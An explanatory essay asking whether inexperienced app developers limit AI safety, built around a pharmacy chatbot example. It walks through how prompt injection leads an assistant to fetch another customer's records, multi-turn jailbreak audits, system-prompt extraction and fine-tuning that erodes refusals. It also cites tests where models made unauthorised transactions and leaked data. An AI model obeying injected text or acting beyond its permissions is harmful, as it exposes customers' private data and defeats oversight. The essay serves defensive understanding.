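# Application Developers Without Machine-Learning Expertise as a Bottleneck for AI Safety

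## How AI models reach the public through other companies' software

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of writing to produce text in reply to text. Training a leading model takes more money and computing power than almost any business has, and only a few companies do it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company that trains a model and offers it to others is a *model provider*. Most businesses that put a model in front of the public are *integrators*, which pay to use a provider's model instead of training their own and write the software around it. The people who use that software often do not know whose model it uses.

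An integrator may be a software firm with its own research staff or one web developer at a chain of shops. Anyone with a payment card can become one by writing a few dozen lines of code, without training in machine learning. This is why some claim that application developers without machine-learning expertise are a bottleneck for AI safety, meaning roughly that their inexperience now limits the safety of AI products more than the models' faults do. The claim may be false, and in this loose form it is also too vague for evidence to count against it.

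### From the provider to the customer

An integrator's software reaches the model through an *API* (application programming interface), which sends text to the provider's computers and returns the answer. Anthropic sells this access as the Claude Platform. Customers connect it to software such as an agency's reporting system, a retailer's customer-service bot and an advertising firm's campaign assistant (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models through their cloud services (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so an integrator may deal day to day with a firm that did not train the model.

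A pharmacy chain might ask its only web developer to add an assistant to its website that answers customers' questions and books appointments. A customer types that he takes blood pressure tablets, asks whether ibuprofen is safe, and requests an appointment for tomorrow. The website passes his message to the chain's own server, which builds a much longer text around it. This text begins with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the integrator places before every conversation. The server then adds passages from the chain's medicine leaflets, the conversation so far, and a description of the tools the model may use, such as one for finding free appointments and one for booking them. It sends everything to the provider with a secret key that identifies the chain as the paying customer.

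The model returns either text for the customer or a request to use a tool, with the date and branch filled in. It cannot book anything by itself. The chain's software carries out or rejects the request and reports the result to the model, which then writes the reply. A model that is allowed to take actions through tools in this way is called an *agent*, and the developer wrote the code that sets its limits.

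Her arrangement is common. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind your key*, tested 444 iPhone apps with working language-model features and found that 355 sent their requests through the app developer's server. At least 60 sent requests directly from the phone to the model provider.

The developer makes most of the decisions below whether or not she thinks of them as decisions.

| Decision | What it means for the pharmacy |
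|---|---|
| Model | A strong, expensive model or a small, cheap one |
| System prompt | What the assistant is for, what it declines, when it hands over to a pharmacist |
| Data sources | Leaflets and opening hours only, or customer records too |
| Tools and permissions | Booking an appointment, and perhaps also cancelling one or reading other customers' bookings |
| Guardrails | Whether anything checks an answer about doses before the customer sees it |
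| Testing | Which questions she tries before launch, how often, and what counts as a pass |
| Monitoring | Whether anyone reads conversations afterwards, and who hears of a complaint |

A *guardrail* is a filter or rule outside the model that checks its inputs or outputs. An *evaluation* is a repeatable test of how often a model or product behaves as it should. She could also pay for *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on her own examples. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reserves the term "downstream developer" for those who modify someone else's model, by fine-tuning or by other means, so it covers only some integrators.

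If the developer doesn't choose a setting, the software's default applies. A *secure default* is a setting that is safe unless someone deliberately changes it. If her booking software instead gives each new tool access to every customer's record until someone restricts it, and she doesn't change this, her AI assistant will launch with that access.

Developers also have to repeat some of the decisions. The business risks that Rijo picks out of Anthropic's filing include fabricated outputs, changing usage limits, and the retirement of models that customers have built their work on. When the provider switches off the version a developer tested, she has to choose another and test again.

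### How many such products there are

Integrators are hard to count accurately because the providers' totals also include firms whose staff only use a chatbot. OpenAI's *One in a million* (2025) reports more than one million business customers, some of which had rolled out ChatGPT to employees while others had built products on the API. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users* has since put the number of businesses at two million, probably with the same mixture. Rijo reports 11,900 Anthropic customers above $100,000, but these also include heavy internal users.

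Traffic is easier to measure. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote in 2026 that the company's APIs process more than 15 billion tokens a minute (Dresser, in *The next phase of enterprise AI*), or more than 21 trillion a day. A token is a word or a piece of one. But the total includes traffic from programmers' tools and back-office automation, most of which the public never sees.

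Gao and colleagues cite an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that apps with language models had reached 17 billion downloads as of 2025, or 13% of all mobile app downloads. The estimate presumably includes the providers' own apps, so it overstates the integrators' share. The researchers also searched the US App Store in October 2025 for keywords such as "GPT" and "AI writer" and found 5,619 distinct apps. Some of those only advertise AI. Six student evaluators tried a sample of 1,092, and of the 666 that they could open and use without paying, 444 had a working language-model feature. If the rest are similar, about 3,700 of the 5,619 have one. The search covered only one country's store for one make of phone, and it left out websites, where the pharmacy's assistant would be.

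Providers have also begun to let integrators offer software inside the providers' own products. OpenAI told developers in *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a recap of its September developer conference, that they can offer their software to 1.2 billion users inside ChatGPT. Small firms can now reach a very large audience without first building their own.

### What "no ML expertise" runs together

The pharmacy's developer could not train a neural network and does not need to. She may lack three kinds of knowledge, and a doctorate in machine learning would give her at most one of them.

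An application developer needs to know how models behave. A model can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. It may answer a question well nine times and badly the tenth. An instruction in the system prompt makes a behaviour likely without guaranteeing it, which surprises people used to software that does exactly what it is programmed to do. In *prompt injection*, a model wrongly treats text from outside, such as a sentence on a web page, as instructions. Understanding these behaviours takes no mathematics, but developers have to learn about them from experience or from someone else.

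Security engineering, a much older field, covers keeping API keys secret, requiring users to log in, giving each component only the access it needs, and logging activity. A web developer may know it well or hardly at all, and may know more about it than a machine-learning researcher does.

Developers also need knowledge of the field in which the assistant will be used. A pharmacist knows that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of some blood pressure drugs and, in certain combinations, strain the kidneys. She also knows that customers leave out important facts, such as that they are pregnant. The model may have learned all of this in training, but somebody has to decide which questions the assistant should refer to a person. Williams and colleagues argue that the companies that build the models are unlikely to have the capacity or the knowledge of each sector to adapt them for so many uses. The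 pharmacy employs plenty of pharmacists, so the problem is more likely to be that nobody consulted them.

Guidance and testing tools help developers who do not know how models fail, and secure defaults can protect even those who never read the guidance. Neither remedy supplies expertise in the application's subject, such as a pharmacist's knowledge of medicines.

### The bottleneck claim as a formula

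A rough formula for the harm a product does in a day makes the claim easier to test:

**expected harm = conversations × rate of model failure × share the application does not catch × harm per case**

Suppose the assistant holds 10,000 conversations a day and the model gives a seriously wrong answer in 0.1% of them (both numbers are invented). That would be 10 failures a day, or 3,650 a year. The third factor determines how many of those reach a customer.

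| Model failure rate | Share not caught | Failures reaching customers per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 10 |
| 0.05% | 100% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.4 |
| 0.05% | 5% | 0.25 |

If the application has no checks, a model that fails half as often reduces the ten daily failures to five. With the original model, a rule that sends questions about doses and drug combinations to a pharmacist catches four failures in five, leaving two. To match that without the rule, a model would have to fail one-fifth as often. Improving the model helps more once the application catches 95% of failures and only 0.5 a day get through. Catching one more failure in every hundred then lowers that number to 0.4, while halving the model's failure rate lowers it to 0.25. The remaining failures are also likely to be the ones that look correct to any filter, so catching more of them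 gets harder.

Because the factors multiply, halving any of them halves the harm, so no single factor is a bottleneck in the way that one slow machine is on a production line. But some factors take less effort to halve than others. The bottleneck claim is therefore that, for products built on rented models, a given amount of effort currently removes more expected harm when spent on the integration than on the model.

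A serious counterargument is that a provider's work can reach many applications at once. If a thousand integrators have the pharmacy's traffic and no checks, a provider that halves the failure rate prevents 5,000 failures a day with a single improvement. To achieve as much through the applications, a thousand developers would have to act, and some will not. The argument is weaker where a provider, or the maker of a popular programming toolkit, can ship a better default to all thousand at once, which counts as better integration even though the integrators did none of the work.

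The formula is crude in other ways. It averages over very different failures, so a wrong opening time and a wrong dose each count as one. Its failure rate applies to ordinary customers, not to an attacker who keeps trying until something breaks. It leaves out harm that involves no model failure, such as a booking database that anyone on the internet can read. The integrator also affects the harm per case, since an assistant that can only propose appointments does less harm when it fails than one that can cancel them.

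The largest simplification is treating the failure rate as a property of the model alone. Suppose that eight of the ten daily failures happen because the leaflets are two years old or because the system prompt never mentions pregnancy. A better model using the same leaflets will repeat the outdated advice. Its replies might, however, include a question about pregnancy even without an instruction from the developer, which would make up for her omission. It is then partly a matter of taste whether to attribute the original failure to the developer or the model.

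### Cascades

Neumann and Singh address this difficulty in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, presented at a 2026 conference. They identify many components between a model and its user, including system prompts, safety filters, knowledge bases, tools, memory and users' personal settings. Some add information, some change how the model handles it, and others suppress part of the answer or alter its format. They use *cascade* to mean the accumulation of these effects as each component acts on the previous one's output.

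Neumann and Singh's main example is a mental-health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee writes that he is feeling overwhelmed, and a database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A rented service classifies this as a mental-health crisis. A second model then receives a crisis plan and writes a therapeutic reply. The episode ends with a formal report on the employee, though he had only had a bad afternoon. The case is hypothetical, but each step is plausible.

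Suppose a pharmacy's chat assistant answers a question about ibuprofen correctly and puts the warning about kidneys in the last sentence. The guardrail approves the answer, but the chat window then cuts long replies to fit a phone screen, which removes the warning. The model's provider never tested the model in that window, and whoever tested the window was checking its layout, so neither would have caught the problem.

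Different people run these components, and Neumann and Singh argue that each of them can generally see and control only their own part. The provider does not know how old the leaflets are, and the developer does not know what the provider changed in training. They borrow a comparison with a blended soup, where, unlike in a salad, it may be impossible to tell which ingredient tastes off, or whether only the combination does. Publishing the model's internals would not solve this, because the software around an open model can stay just as opaque. Agents add to the difficulty because they choose tools while they run, so the chain of components may differ from one conversation to the next.

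On this account, both usual kinds of safety test leave gaps. Testing the model alone misses everything the integrator added. Testing the finished application can show that something went wrong, but often not why, and it may never trigger a component that only switches on under certain conditions.

The paper is a conceptual argument with a short survey of existing audits. It does not measure how often cascades harm people, so it cannot settle whether effort should go into the model or the integration. It does weaken the version of the bottleneck claim that blames only developers' ignorance, because some of what developers don't know is hidden from them, and training in machine learning would not reveal it. Neumann and Singh accept that developers routinely test their applications before launch, but add that these tests tend to cover the uses the developers had in mind.

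## Which safeguards an integrator inherits and which it must add

A public chatbot may decline a dangerous request or show a helpline number. Some of these safeguards come from the model and some from the provider's app. The pharmacy's developer rents only the model, so her assistant lacks the app's safeguards. She has probably used a public chatbot and may have seen it respond this way, so she may assume that her assistant will do the same because it runs on the same model.

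### Three layers

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) sorts safeguards into three layers. The innermost is the model's own behaviour. After a model has learned to produce text, its provider trains it further to decline harmful requests and handle sensitive ones with care. This training changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, so every product built on that version starts with the same trained behaviour. But this safeguard is far from reliable. Steel and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the training mainly shapes the opening words of an answer and tends to fail over a long conversation.

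Providers also run filters on API traffic. Many are *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories such as permitted and forbidden. They can check a request before it reaches the model and an answer before it reaches the customer. The filtering an integrator inherits depends on the provider. Google's API applies a child-safety classifier that the other APIs in the audit lack. OpenAI offers moderation as a separate service that the developer has to call.

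The outermost layer is the provider's own app, with its system prompt, further filters and product features. Anthropic describes a typical arrangement in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). It trains its model, Claude, to treat political viewpoints even-handedly, and the system prompt of its app, Claude.ai, includes instructions to do so in every conversation. When someone asks the app where to vote, a banner points them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. An integrator gets the training but has to write its own instructions and build its own banner.

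*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic states it applies no default system prompt to API requests. Anthropic and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, publish their apps' system prompts, so a developer who knew they were missing could copy them. OpenAI and Meta don't publish theirs.

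A provider's app also has information about its users that an API request lacks. In January 2026 OpenAI began using account history and behaviour to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, and it restricts the app's settings if it estimates that they are. An API request includes no history unless the integrator adds it, so nothing would alert the pharmacy's assistant that a customer is twelve.

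| Safeguard | Where it operates | Does the pharmacy's assistant get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model's weights | Yes, unless someone retrains the model |
| Filters on API traffic | The provider's servers | Partly, depending on provider and settings |
| The provider's system prompt | The provider's app | No |
| Banners and automatic helpline notices | The provider's app | No |
| Age estimates from account history | The provider's app | No |

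### The same models through the API and the app

Cantor and colleagues measured how much the outer layer matters for questions about suicide, some of which a pharmacy's assistant might well receive. They used 30 questions that 13 clinicians had earlier sorted into five levels of risk. In March 2026 they put each question to five models, 100 times through the public app and 100 times through an API without a system prompt, for 30,000 answers in total. Another model classified each answer as "direct" if it gave the information requested, or as not direct if it refused, deflected or offered only a general safety message. Its labels matched those of human coders in 96% of a sample of 300.

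The models answered directly 77.4% of the time through the API and 62.2% through the apps. The gap was wider for riskier questions. At the second-highest risk level, 80.1% of API answers were direct, compared with 48.4% of app answers. At the highest level, the figures were 24.8% and 4.6%.

That highest level contains six questions. Three ask outright how to make an attempt succeed. The models gave no direct answers to these through the API and only three through the apps, all from Google's Gemini. Integrators therefore do inherit trained refusals when the request is blunt. Almost all of the gap comes from the other three, which are factual questions about lethality. The gap also differs greatly between models, as the totals for all six questions show.

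| Model | Direct answers through the API, of 600 | Direct answers in the app, of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 1 | 35 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 289 | 0 |
| Gemini (3 Flash Preview) | 95 | 86 |
| Grok (4.1 Fast) | 258 | 16 |
| Llama (4 Scout) | 100 | 1 |

On these questions, a developer who chose GPT-5.3 would have started with more caution than ChatGPT users got, but one who chose Claude would have lost a protection that had worked every time in the app.

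A direct answer is not always a bad one. In one of the 30 questions, someone says he is having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. Grok answered it directly every time through the API and never in the app. Counting direct answers makes the app look safer, but it may have served such a person worse. The researchers therefore put most weight on the questions about methods and lethality, for which 47.7% of answers were direct through the APIs and 23.9% in the apps.

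Single-question tests do not show what happens when a user persists. Steel and colleagues had one model play a determined user who starts with something harmless and works towards a harmful goal over up to 20 turns. One such goal was to get material that encourages a child to self-harm. A second model scored the replies, and an attack counted as successful if a reply was convincing and specific. They made 420 attempts in English and French, 60 on each API or app.

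Attacks on Gemini succeeded 62% of the time through the API and 67% in the app, so the app's outer layer added essentially no protection. For ChatGPT, the rate was 62% through the API and 38% in the app. The app mostly served a smaller model than the one the researchers tested through the API, so they could not tell whether the safeguards or the different model caused the drop. For Claude, the rates were 2% through the API and about 7% in the app. Meta AI had no public API at the time. Attacks on its app succeeded 5% of the time because a classifier blocked 87% of the conversations. It blocked most of them at the harmless opening message, which suggests that it would also block many legitimate questions.

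Claude thus resisted sustained pressure better than any other model in this audit, but was also among the models that most readily answered Cantor and colleagues' questions. The two teams tested different versions of Claude and different behaviors. A model may state a fact about lethality when asked once and still resist 20 turns of pressure to write something harmful. A developer who picks a model for its good score on one test therefore learns little about how it would perform on the other.

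A new model version can also change the safeguards an integrator inherits. Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, and the researchers repeated all their API attacks on it. The overall success rate rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%. But the number of successful attacks aimed at self-harm content fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while the number aimed at the cyberbullying of children rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. These are small numbers, but a developer who retested only one of the topics could easily have misjudged the upgrade.

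A model can behave differently through its API than in its app, even under the same name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied whether two pre-2026 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, encourage delusions and conspiracy theories. The researchers ran 14 opening messages through each model's API and app, with a third model playing the user, and two research assistants graded the replies in the resulting 56 conversations of 20 turns each. With GPT-4o, harmful behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions was nearly twice as intense through the API, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the gap was smaller and the app did slightly worse.

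The researchers then compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with those of an earlier benchmark that had used the same 14 openings in August. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user or calming them. By October, helpful behaviour far outweighed harmful behaviour. Both tests used an API address that OpenAI describes as following its chat product, so a developer who had built on it would have received a very different model without changing any code. These numbers are rough because each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations and the two graders agreed only moderately. Both this study and the Canadian audit also reached the APIs through a broker, OpenRouter, which may have affected what they received.

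The fourth comparison measures how often answers are filtered. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini and ChatGPT in October 2025, each preceded by the same short instruction. An AI judge classified 18% of answers from the apps as moderated, compared with 9% from Gemini's API and 13% from ChatGPT's, but it agreed with the human annotators only about half the time. A separate classifier put the share at 82% for the apps and 58% for the APIs. Both methods found more moderation in the apps, but their results differ too much to establish the size of the gap. More filtering also doesn't necessarily make answers safer, because some of the questions, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square, pose no obvious danger, and filtering the answers to them protects nobody.

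Taken together, the results favour the apps, though not reliably enough for a developer to guess how her own model behaves.

### The dispute over Claude's election answers

The difference between app and API became a subject of public argument before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, had commissioned a test of how seven AI products answer common questions from voters. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. By another count, 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude did worst, with one wrong or outdated answer in three.

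NPR covered the findings on November 2 in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic's spokesman objected that part of the research had used an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had found Claude's API and web answers comparable in a separate internal check.

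Both may be right. If the missing safeguard was the TurboVote banner, comparing the wording of the answers would not have shown that it was missing. The banner would not have corrected a wrong deadline, but it might have sent the voter to a source with the right one.

Anthropic's defence implies that a voter-information service built on its API might lack the same safeguards, so it hardly matters to integrators who was right. The spokesman also told NPR that Anthropic had recently changed the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its responses to people who ask for voting advice. Integrators do not receive that change, because the instructions are part of the app. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concern elections or voting, whereas nearly all conversations in an integrator's voting guide would.

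### Can an integrator do better than the provider?

The main objection to these comparisons is that a bare API is meant to lack the safeguards of a consumer product. A service that trains helpline volunteers needs a model that will discuss suicide frankly, and a provider's consumer safeguards would interfere with that. Cantor and colleagues accept that providers leave the API open partly so that developers can fit safeguards to their own use.

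An integrator also has options that the provider lacks. ChatGPT has to deal with almost any subject, but the pharmacy's assistant can refuse everything except medicines and appointments. It can also hand a worrying conversation to a pharmacist in the shop. These safeguards could easily work better than the provider's.

In terms of the earlier formula, the API results help estimate how often the model fails, but not what share of those failures the application catches. In Cantor and colleagues' averages, the API answered 24.8% of the riskiest questions directly, compared with 4.6% for the apps. To match the apps, an integrator's checks would have to stop about four in five of the API's direct answers to those questions, and two in five at the next risk level down. A rule that passes any mention of suicide to a person would probably stop that many when questions are as explicit as these, but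 it would work less well for customers who never use the word.

Adding a helpline number is easier, but it doesn't stop a harmful answer. In Steel and colleagues' attacks on self-harm topics, a helpline or similar resource appeared in 49 of 84 conversations. In three of those, the model also supplied the harmful material.

Cantor and colleagues expect products with their own system prompts to fall between the API and the app. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it, and a system prompt can also make the model's answers worse. They mention a child who tells a video game character about suicidal thoughts. If the developer has instructed the model never to break character, the child may get a worse answer than the bare API would have given.

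None of the four comparisons tested a finished third-party product. Some evidence on such products comes from *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review of 11 studies from 2021 to 2025. Chatbots that clinicians designed around evidence performed fairly well. Almost all commercial mental-health apps without clinical validation handled crises inadequately, and in one study 48% of the apps tested never directed a suicidal user to emergency services. The review concludes that clinical design matters more than the underlying technology.

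This supports the objection, since careful integrators evidently can build something safer. It also shows that many don't, even in mental health, where a crisis is easy to foresee. But the review has no figures for the models behind the apps, so it cannot show whether the apps' makers made those models safer or less safe. Finding out would require testing a sample of finished products and the underlying models alone with the same questions.

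### Losing trained refusals by accident

Trained refusals are the only safeguard in the table that every integrator inherits in full. The minority that fine-tune their models can accidentally damage these refusals.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on widely used, harmless datasets could weaken its refusals. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reports that others have since found the same effect in several model families and in models adapted for medicine, finance and law.

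Suppose the pharmacy fine-tunes a model on 100 of its own replies about opening hours and prescriptions to give the assistant the right tone. In every example, the assistant does what the user asks. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make such replies more likely, and none of the examples trains the model to keep refusing any requests.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had given almost no unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the share of unsafe answers rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A developer who checked whether her fine-tuned assistant still gave good answers would have seen little wrong.

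Guo and colleagues compared fine-tuning on the examples that most strongly moved the weights against the safety training, the examples that did so least, and a random selection. All three did comparable damage to safety. This suggests that a few conflicting examples don't fully explain the damage, as an earlier account proposed, and that a developer can't prevent it just by finding and removing them.

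They argue instead that the model still recognises a harmful request, but that this no longer leads it to refuse. As the fine-tuned model processed the request, the signal for refusing still built up, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher. The researchers also measured *sharpness*, which is how much the probability of the correct response changes when the weights are changed slightly in the direction that affects it most. In part of the model's last layer, fine-tuning multiplied the sharpness for refusals by 11.2 and the sharpness for science answers by only 1.2. Further small changes to that part of the model could therefore easily disrupt refusals, but not general knowledge.

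If this account is right, the damage should be easy to repair, and a few examples of appropriate refusals did restore the behaviour. Techniques that limit how much fine-tuning can change the model also reduced the early damage, though they became less effective as the training data grew. The researchers needed access to the models' weights for these measurements, so the results do not show how much of the behaviour a model would lose in a provider's own fine-tuning service.

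Checking the training data for harmful content offers little protection. As *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, harmless examples pass such a check because they contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) think that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that they are releasing a less safe model. This is their judgement, not a survey result, but it is easy to believe when the usual data and quality checks find no problems.

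General-purpose models often become less safe when they are adapted for medicine. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares two II-Medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that three medical models were less safe than the general models they were built from, while a fourth, UltraMedical, was consistently safer. A model can evidently gain medical knowledge without losing its refusals, but someone has to make sure that it keeps them.

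An integrator can inherit this damage without doing any fine-tuning. Thousands of fine-tuned models are free to download from public sites such as Hugging Face, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations reusing them without repeating the original safety training. The paper found about 2,700 models derived from four small originals. It examined only 14 closely and deliberately included some that their makers had intended to be unsafe, so its results don't show how many of the rest are damaged. Still, a developer who downloads a model under a familiar name cannot assume that it has kept the original's safeguards.

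An integrator who fine-tunes a model would have to test it more than once, ideally beside the original. Fraser and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores. Steel and colleagues found similar instability in products that nobody had retrained. When they repeated an attack with the same goal, some attempts succeeded and others failed in 27% of cases.

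## Hostile instructions in outside text, and software with too many permissions

Most of the failures described so far happen by chance, but in prompt injection an attacker causes one deliberately by getting the model to treat their text as instructions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish this from *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. Trained refusals help less against injection because the attacker's request can look like ordinary work. For example, a pharmacy's assistant that routinely looks up bookings has no reason to refuse a request to look up another.

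### How a message becomes an action

Suppose the pharmacy's developer adds a tool for customers who have forgotten when their appointment is. It takes a customer number and returns that person's bookings, with the reason for each. She connects the tool through the account that the shop's booking software uses. That account can read every customer's record, and creating one with narrower access would have taken her an afternoon.

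An attacker asks the pharmacy's chat about opening hours. In the same message, he adds an instruction to look up another person's customer number, worded as if it came from the pharmacy. The server includes his message in the text it sends to the provider, with markers showing where the developer's instructions end and the customer's words begin. The model is trained to give the developer's part more weight, but the right wording can overcome this tendency.

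If it does, the model returns a request to use the lookup tool with the number the attacker supplied. The chain's server carries out the request because the account has permission to read any record. The model then puts the result in its reply, and the attacker learns when a stranger is coming in and why.

Databases once had a weakness similar to prompt injection, but programs can now send a database the command and the customer's words separately, as Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains. A language model receives both as one text. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) therefore calls the flaw structural. The paper "Prompt Injection as Role Confusion", quoted in Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), predicts that defenders will keep blocking attacks one by one unless models genuinely perceive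 whose words they are reading.

In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to use the chat, because he plants his instructions in text the assistant will read later. He could book an appointment and put an instruction in the notes field, which the assistant would read the next morning when a pharmacist asks it to summarise the day's bookings. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an assistant to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. A developer who tests her assistant only by typing hostile messages into the chat window will miss these attacks.

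### The combination that makes it dangerous

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database. An attacker can steal data by injection only if the assistant can read private data, takes in outside text, and can send data out or act on it. The integrator decides whether one product does all three.

| What the assistant has | What a successful injection can do |
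|---|---|
| Private records, outside text, and a way to send data or act | Deliver other customers' records to the attacker |
| No private records | Produce odd replies or fill the diary with false appointments |
| No outside text | Nothing, since no outsider can get an instruction in |
| No way to send data or act | Distort what a member of staff reads, while the records stay inside |

A public chat assistant has to read what customers type, and its replies can carry data out, so the developer is left with restricting its access to private records. She can require customers to log in and have her server take the customer number from the login rather than from the model. An attacker may still fool the model, but the lookup can then give him only his own bookings.

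The pharmacist's morning summary needs both the records and the notes that customers wrote, so she has to block the routes by which data could leave. The assistant that writes the summary should have no tool for sending mail or opening web pages. Its window should not load pictures from arbitrary web addresses, because an address can carry data to whoever runs the site. Products ship without these restrictions partly because each one removes a feature that somebody may have wanted.

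Such restrictions mostly reduce the harm per case in the formula for expected harm. If the chain has 200,000 customers (another invented number), one successful attack on the original tool could expose up to 200,000 records, given enough lookups. Using a model that attackers fool half as often halves the expected loss, while tying the lookup to the login removes nearly all of it and takes one developer perhaps a day.

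### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes ranked lists of software risks for developers. In August 2026 it released a new edition of its list for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports the ranking. The examples here use the pharmacy.

| Rank | Risk | At the pharmacy |
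|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | A booking note gives the assistant orders |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A reply contains another customer's prescription |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The assistant can cancel bookings although it only needs to find them |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | A downloaded component contains hostile code |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone slips a false leaflet into the collection |
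| 6 | Unbounded consumption | A stranger's script runs up the bill for the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | The assistant states a wrong dose with confidence |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | A customer gets the assistant to repeat its system prompt |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The leaflet search also returns staff documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | The website runs code that the model wrote into a reply |

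OWASP (2026) drew on hundreds of experts and thousands of real incidents, and ranks prompt injection as the top risk. That ranking depends on the experts' judgment, because injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that security teams defend against it heavily, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the records would look the same if attackers rarely tried it or if their victims never noticed.

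The evidence on excessive agency is firmer. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, said in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the ranking, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* attributes the rise to applications giving models more tools. The ranking is limited as evidence for the bottleneck claim because it compares risks within applications, not whether integrators or providers could reduce them more easily.

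### Common mistakes and the rule that prevents them

OWASP traces excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The pharmacy's assistant would have all three if its booking tool could also cancel appointments, the tool's account could read every record, and cancellations went through without anyone confirming them. Developers can easily make the mistake of giving the tool an account with every permission, because everything then works in testing. A narrower account produces error messages until the developer finds out which permissions it needs.

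A developer who notices the danger may tell the assistant in the system prompt never to reveal other customers' bookings. This will usually work, so the developer can easily mistake it for a security boundary.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that written instructions can reduce a model's unauthorised actions but not eliminate them. OpenAI tested models in simulated office software, with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions that made mistakes more likely. It then repeated the tests with a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. The newer GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while its rate of leaking data hardly changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). The policy was worth having, but a 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions is still too high for a bank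 to rely on it as a security control.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reports a larger effect in a test system for screening job applicants. Instructions hidden in résumés swayed the models about 96% of the time, and ordinary recruiters who asked for exceptions that only an administrator may grant succeeded about 65% of the time. The researchers then had the application state in the prompt who was asking and what that person was allowed to change, and they marked the résumé as evidence rather than instructions. The rates fell to below 6% and to 1% respectively, though the benefit varied between models. These controls only inform the model of the rules. Roy and colleagues note that the application must still check who users are and enforce their permissions for later actions.

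Another mistake is to keep secrets in the system prompt, such as a database password or a staff discount code. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume that outsiders can recover the prompt. A customer who gets the model to recite it learns little of value if it contains only instructions about tone and topics, but a database password could let them bypass the assistant and reach the data directly.

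The same design rule covers all of these mistakes. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the previous edition of the list, recommends that the systems behind the model check every request and decide whether the action is allowed. The booking system would then reject any request from the model for bookings that don't belong to the logged-in customer.

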